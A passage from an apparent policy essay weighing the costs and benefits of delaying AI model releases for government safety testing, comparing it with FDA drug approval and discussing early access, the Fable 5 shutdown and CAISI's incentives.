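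Someone waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, whereas a patient waiting for the first effective drug may have no alternative. A patient who takes a risky drug mostly risks their own health, but a model that helps someone make a weapon endangers people who never agreed to take the risk.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the test prevents. In the earlier worked example, an untested model had a 20% chance of a fault that would do $400 million of harm. If a public tester finds four out of five such faults, it prevents an expected $64 million of harm, at an expected cost of about $5 million for fixes. A month's delay would then be justified if it cost the public less than about $59 million. A month's use of a popular model might easily be worth more than that. But if the fault could do $40 billion of harm, the same test would justify a delay costing more than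 $6 billion. The case for making companies wait is much stronger for weapons and large cyberattacks than for everyday errors.

The order's rules on early access could reduce the harm from waiting, since security teams can start using a model to fix their software before the public gets it. Out of Control supports both early access and voluntary testing. The shutdown of Fable 5 had the opposite effect. Dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems.

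An approval process would also change which mistakes officials fear most. FDA staff worry about approving something harmful because the public will blame them for it. CAISI doesn't approve anything, and it belongs to a department that wants American AI companies to grow, so its officials currently have more to fear from being too strict than from being too lenient.
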